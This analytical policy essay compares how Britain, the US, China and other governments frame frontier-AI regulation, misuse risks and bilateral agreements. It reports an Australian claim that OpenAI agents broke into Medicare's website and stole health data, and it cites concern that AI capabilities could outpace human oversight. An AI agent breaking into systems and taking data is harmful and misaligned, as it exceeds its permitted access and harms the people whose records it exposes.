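Ministers worry that strict rules on frontier AI will push activity abroad, just as some DNA orders would move across the border if one country made suppliers check their customers and its neighbour did not. They therefore often justify their own policy by describing another country's. They use comparisons to attract investment ("our rules are lighter"), to claim influence ("our testers see more"), to justify regulatory restraint ("our rivals will not stop") and to justify regulatory action ("our allies are already moving"). Anyone can check these claims against law and practice, and several that ministers made in 2026 are poorly supported.

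### Britain's lighter rules and unusual access

In August 2026 the British government still favoured a lighter approach to AI than the EU's and wanted Britain to be Europe's leading destination for AI investment, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The British approach is lighter for frontier developers because no British law requires them to assess risks or report incidents, while the EU can fine them for failing to do either.

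It is less clear that lighter rules bring developers to Britain. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever its offices are. A developer that moved its laboratory from Paris to London would still have to comply unless it also gave up its EU profits, which could be far larger than its compliance costs. A country can compete more effectively through rules that depend on where a developer works, such as planning permission, taxes or copyright law on training, though Narayan, the AI minister, regards British copyright law as an obstacle to training frontier models.

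Light rules in Britain will also do little to attract American data centres if President Trump penalises companies that try to build them outside the United States. He announced such penalties on 20 November, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Governments that compete by loosening rules could all end up with weaker rules than they want. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's representative warned of such a race to the bottom at a UN meeting in July. There are some signs of one. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses by 16 months, New York rewrote its frontier law to resemble California's, and Britain's AI bill never arrived. But the European Commission started on schedule to enforce the duties on frontier developers, which are the EU rules that deal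 with weapons and hacking. So far, competition seems to have delayed new rules more than it has removed existing ones.

In August, Narayan said that only the United States matched Britain's access to frontier models, which was a claim to influence. AISI lost access in September, which undercut the claim. Narayan had also left out the European Commission, which had just gained a legal right of access. The Commission has so far preferred asking questions to using that right, so AISI may well have seen more unreleased models, but only with their developers' consent.

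### Burnham's four guardrails

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has tried to use AISI's reputation to win Britain a diplomatic role. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). He argued that Britain was uniquely placed to do this because it was America's closest ally and had deep ties with the EU.

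Britain's closeness to Washington also limits what it can sign. Around the time of Burnham's speech, 22 countries backed a declaration by Finland and Norway that called for human control of frontier AI and a global oversight system, but Britain and the United States did not. Citing an unnamed person familiar with the government's thinking, the Armenian news site mitk.am (2026) reports that ministers feared a formal agreement would alienate the White House. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, warned that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain out of the coordinating role if they could.

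On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency. His main reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. He quoted a letter from AISI, which was "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* adds that AISI saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

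The compact would have four guardrails, as 10 Downing Street set them out:

1. AI systems do what people want, and people can notice a failure and intervene.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how well developers manage the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

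Only the last guardrail, which also covers medical research, therefore mentions criminals and terrorists. It is also the vaguest of the four, because it does not specify who should keep AI away from bad actors or how. The second and third could do more against misuse in practice. Quick incident reporting might reveal that a gang had found a way round a filter, and an outside expert might find the weakness before the gang did.

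Britain does not yet meet the standard it is proposing, because incident reporting and outside testing are still voluntary for developers there. The EU comes closer to meeting the second and third guardrails. Britain has presented its rules as lighter than the EU's, but it is now asking the G20 to accept a standard closer to the EU's.

Burnham also has little time. AISI is to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month, but leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. At the rate AISI had measured by June, some cyber capabilities would almost triple in the year before the summit.

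According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico, few people know what form the compact will take. Burnham will probably avoid any big step in Miami and begin with private talks. One senior figure familiar with the discussions spoke of something like a "coalition of the willing". Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who brought the G20 together after the 2008 financial crisis. Brown had the advantage that every large economy was already suffering from the same crisis, whereas the American government now believes it is winning at AI.

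A coalition without the United States could still agree on reporting and testing standards, and companies that wanted to sell in its members' markets might follow them. But like a British law on access, the coalition could not make an American developer defy the US government.

### American leadership as a reason for restraint

At an international AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams (2026). He argued that "bureaucracies and centralized control" would get in the way of adoption.

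Less than four months later, users around the world lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, and selected American organisations were the first to regain Mythos 5. This was a kind of global governance, because one government's decision had worldwide effect. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had described the American position more exactly in May, implying that Washington would accept global rules if it wrote them. He said the administration would put American practices and values into its approach and "roll those out to the world", as AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports.

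The State Department has tried to build support for that view. Thirty-five countries signed a declaration on 25 June at a meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, said the declaration reflected the idea that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. The order against Anthropic's models was still in force when the countries signed. Helberg separately defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing advanced models, partly to protect friendly countries from attack.

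A government's membership of the group is weak evidence of its policy at home. The EU was a member, and five weeks later it began enforcing the AI Act against frontier developers. Finland and Norway were also members, and in September they put forward the declaration on human control.

On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". It was the third time in three days that he had rejected calls for safety rules (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own*.

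His claim about existing powers is partly right, since the Commerce Department had used export law against Anthropic in June. But the legal basis for that was doubtful, and criminal law rarely applies to careless developers. Two weeks after the post, Trump signed the White House Accord, so even his administration did not want to rely only on a clever president.

Trump also claims a larger US lead over China than figures from Stanford HAI and Epoch AI support. On 26 September he said the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Stanford HAI reports a gap of 2.7 per cent, and Epoch AI reports a gap of six to seven months for open-weight models in cyber capability.

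A narrow lead could strengthen Trump's argument, because a country that is barely ahead has more to lose by slowing down. But that is an argument against pausing development, and it has little force against most measures to prevent misuse. A developer can check its customers' identities or watch for repeated attempts to make a weapon without slowing the training of its next model. The main exception is a long delay before release, which gives rivals time to sell their own models.

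### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American officials have also cited their lead as a reason they can safely negotiate with China. According to *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026), Bessent said on 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He said the talks were possible "because we are in the lead". Trump has drawn the opposite conclusion from the same lead, that America need not make rules with China.

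The best-documented agreements date from President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, also announced both in *Urgent* (2026).

In prepared remarks on 10 November, Bessent went further and said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The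 Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more modest. Xi called on both countries to communicate and coordinate on AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The account does not mention joint guardrails or military decisions.

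| Commitment | Evidence for it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Written summaries from both governments, September | What it will produce |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written summaries from both governments, September | Which incidents each side would report |
| AI stays under human control | Xi's appeal in China's written account, November | Whether Trump accepted it as a commitment |
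| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's prepared remarks, November | Whether China has agreed |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's spoken remarks, November | What they are and when they would apply |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's spoken remarks, November | What counts as involvement, and who would check |
| Keeping powerful models from non-state actors | Bessent's spoken remarks, May | Whether the protocol exists |

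Even the September summaries are each government's own account of what it agreed, and neither is a treaty. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Bessent may have described a real agreement, since leaders often agree in private to things that one side prefers not to publish, but other governments can't rely on a promise that only one party has described.

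In May, the stated reason for talking was criminals and terrorists, but the summaries agreed in September mention only risks and incidents in general. In November, Xi praised cooperation against telephone and online fraud, but he listed it alongside drugs and the return of illegal immigrants, as police work separate from AI. The two governments may therefore do more against fraudsters through their police than through their AI dialogue.

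China is building its own institution. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. Chinese leaders can present this as openness and contrast it with American restrictions. That contrast is somewhat persuasive for users abroad who lost access to Fable 5 in June, but China's draft export controls could give Beijing similar power to withhold models.

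### India, Japan and Australia

Most governments do not have a leading frontier developer to regulate. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. That leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries, including India, Japan and Australia.

All three governments have described their approach as favouring innovation. India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 made "innovation over restraint" one of seven principles and found no need for a separate AI law at that stage. They listed malicious use and threats to national security among the risks, and relied on existing law to deal with offenders. The bombing near Delhi's Red Fort happened within days. Indian police could investigate the plotter who had researched explosives with ChatGPT,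 but only OpenAI could change how the model answered later users.

Japan's government wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 lists crime first among the harms that improper use of AI could encourage, before leaks of personal data and breaches of copyright. The Act lets officials investigate harmful cases and advise companies, but sets no fines. Japan has instead sought influence through international standards. In 2023, as chair of the G7 group of rich democracies, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which encourages developers to report voluntarily on how they manage risks. The G7 updated the reporting system in May 2026, but its leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted a month later.

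Australia came closest to imposing legal duties. In 2024 its government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but in its National AI Plan of December 2025 it chose to rely on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute. The plan's three goals were to capture AI's opportunities, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe. Australia also joined the Five Eyes warning about hacking in June 2026.

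According to mitk.am, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the UN in September that OpenAI's agents had broken into the website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and stolen health data. Gina Neff, who runs a technology research centre at Cambridge, objected to calling this a rogue agent and described it as cybercrime against a state. Her description places responsibility on people, although such a case would be hard to prosecute. Australia's government can punish an Australian who misuses a model much more easily than it can supervise an experiment in California.

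Australia was among the 22 countries that backed the September declaration. Acting with others appeals to a government that can do little alone, and officials often cite the number of participants as an argument in itself. In New Delhi in February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of "huge consensus" on the summit's declaration and hoped that more than 80 countries would endorse it. A long list of signatories can reassure a cautious government that it will not be acting alone, but declarations of this kind create no legal duties, so the other signatories may not have changed their laws.

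Suppose a small importing country required its own tests, which cost a developer €50 million a year, and the developer made only €30 million in profit there before paying for them. The developer would do better to withhold its models, and local hospitals and banks would lose a tool for finding flaws in their systems. If the country instead accepted the results of tests that the developer already runs for the EU, the extra cost might be €1 million, and the developer would probably stay. Importing countries can therefore demand more if their requirements match those of a large market, but they then have to accept that market's judgement of which risks matter.

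Their other option is to use open-weight models. This would make them less dependent on the US government, but many would then rely on Chinese developers for newer versions.

Importing governments may also have other priorities. In consultations before the July UN meeting, governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most others put safety first. A government worried about being cut off from AI has less reason to press for rules that might delay AI's arrival.

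### Whether a common enemy makes agreement easier

Governments that compete over AI still have reasons to cooperate against criminals and terrorists. A pathogen engineered with the help of AI could spread to any country, including the one that trained the model. In May officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use Anthropic's Mythos to disrupt the world's financial system, in which both the United States and China have a great deal to lose. Governments already agree about some crimes. In June the G7 leaders, including Trump, called for coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, even though his administration rejects global governance of AI.

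UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is also an encouraging precedent. It requires every state to prevent non-state actors from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council adopted it unanimously in 2004, with votes from China, Russia and the United States.

Governments have less of a common interest in preventing hacking. Some tolerate ransomware gangs that attack only foreigners, and some hire criminals for operations they want to be able to deny. Such a government may benefit when attackers are better equipped, at least until the gangs start attacking targets in its own country, such as hospitals.

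Governments also disagree about who is a terrorist. UN members have negotiated over a comprehensive convention on terrorism since the 1990s without agreeing on a definition. A government that treats peaceful separatists as terrorists could use an agreement on AI misuse to demand the separatists' chat records from a foreign company. Resolution 1540 avoids this problem by defining a non-state actor as someone who acts without a state's lawful authority. An AI agreement could also avoid it by listing forbidden acts, such as helping to make a nerve agent, without using the word "terrorist".

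Military and intelligence uses are a harder obstacle to agreement. A model that finds software flaws for criminals can also find them for spies, so neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give up the capability. Resolution 1540 worked partly because it didn't restrict states' own weapons. A similar AI agreement would restrict what private users could get and leave intelligence agencies free to use more powerful models. That might suit both governments, but each would still suspect the other of passing tools to hackers it controls. Bessent has already used the danger of misuse to argue for competition, saying that a technological lead was America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Agreement on biological misuse is more promising, since nearly every state has formally renounced biological weapons.

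Joint testing could also expose security flaws, because a tester may have to reveal one that nobody has fixed to show that a model can break into a power station. The two countries would also start with unequal access to each other's models. American testers could examine Kimi K3 without China's permission because its developer had published the weights, but Chinese testers have no such access to closed American models. In September, Trump seemed to rule out granting it when he said that a country in the lead does not "open it up". Sharing test methods would reveal less than sharing models, though even a list of questions about pathogens shows what the testers consider dangerous.

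Governments can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing measures that don't involve access to a model. They could warn each other about a gang's methods through the incident channel without disclosing how they detected the gang. They could also agree to make DNA suppliers screen orders. Suppliers in Shanghai and Boston can check sequences against the same list of pathogens without learning anything about the other country's AI, and if both have to screen, neither loses customers to the other.
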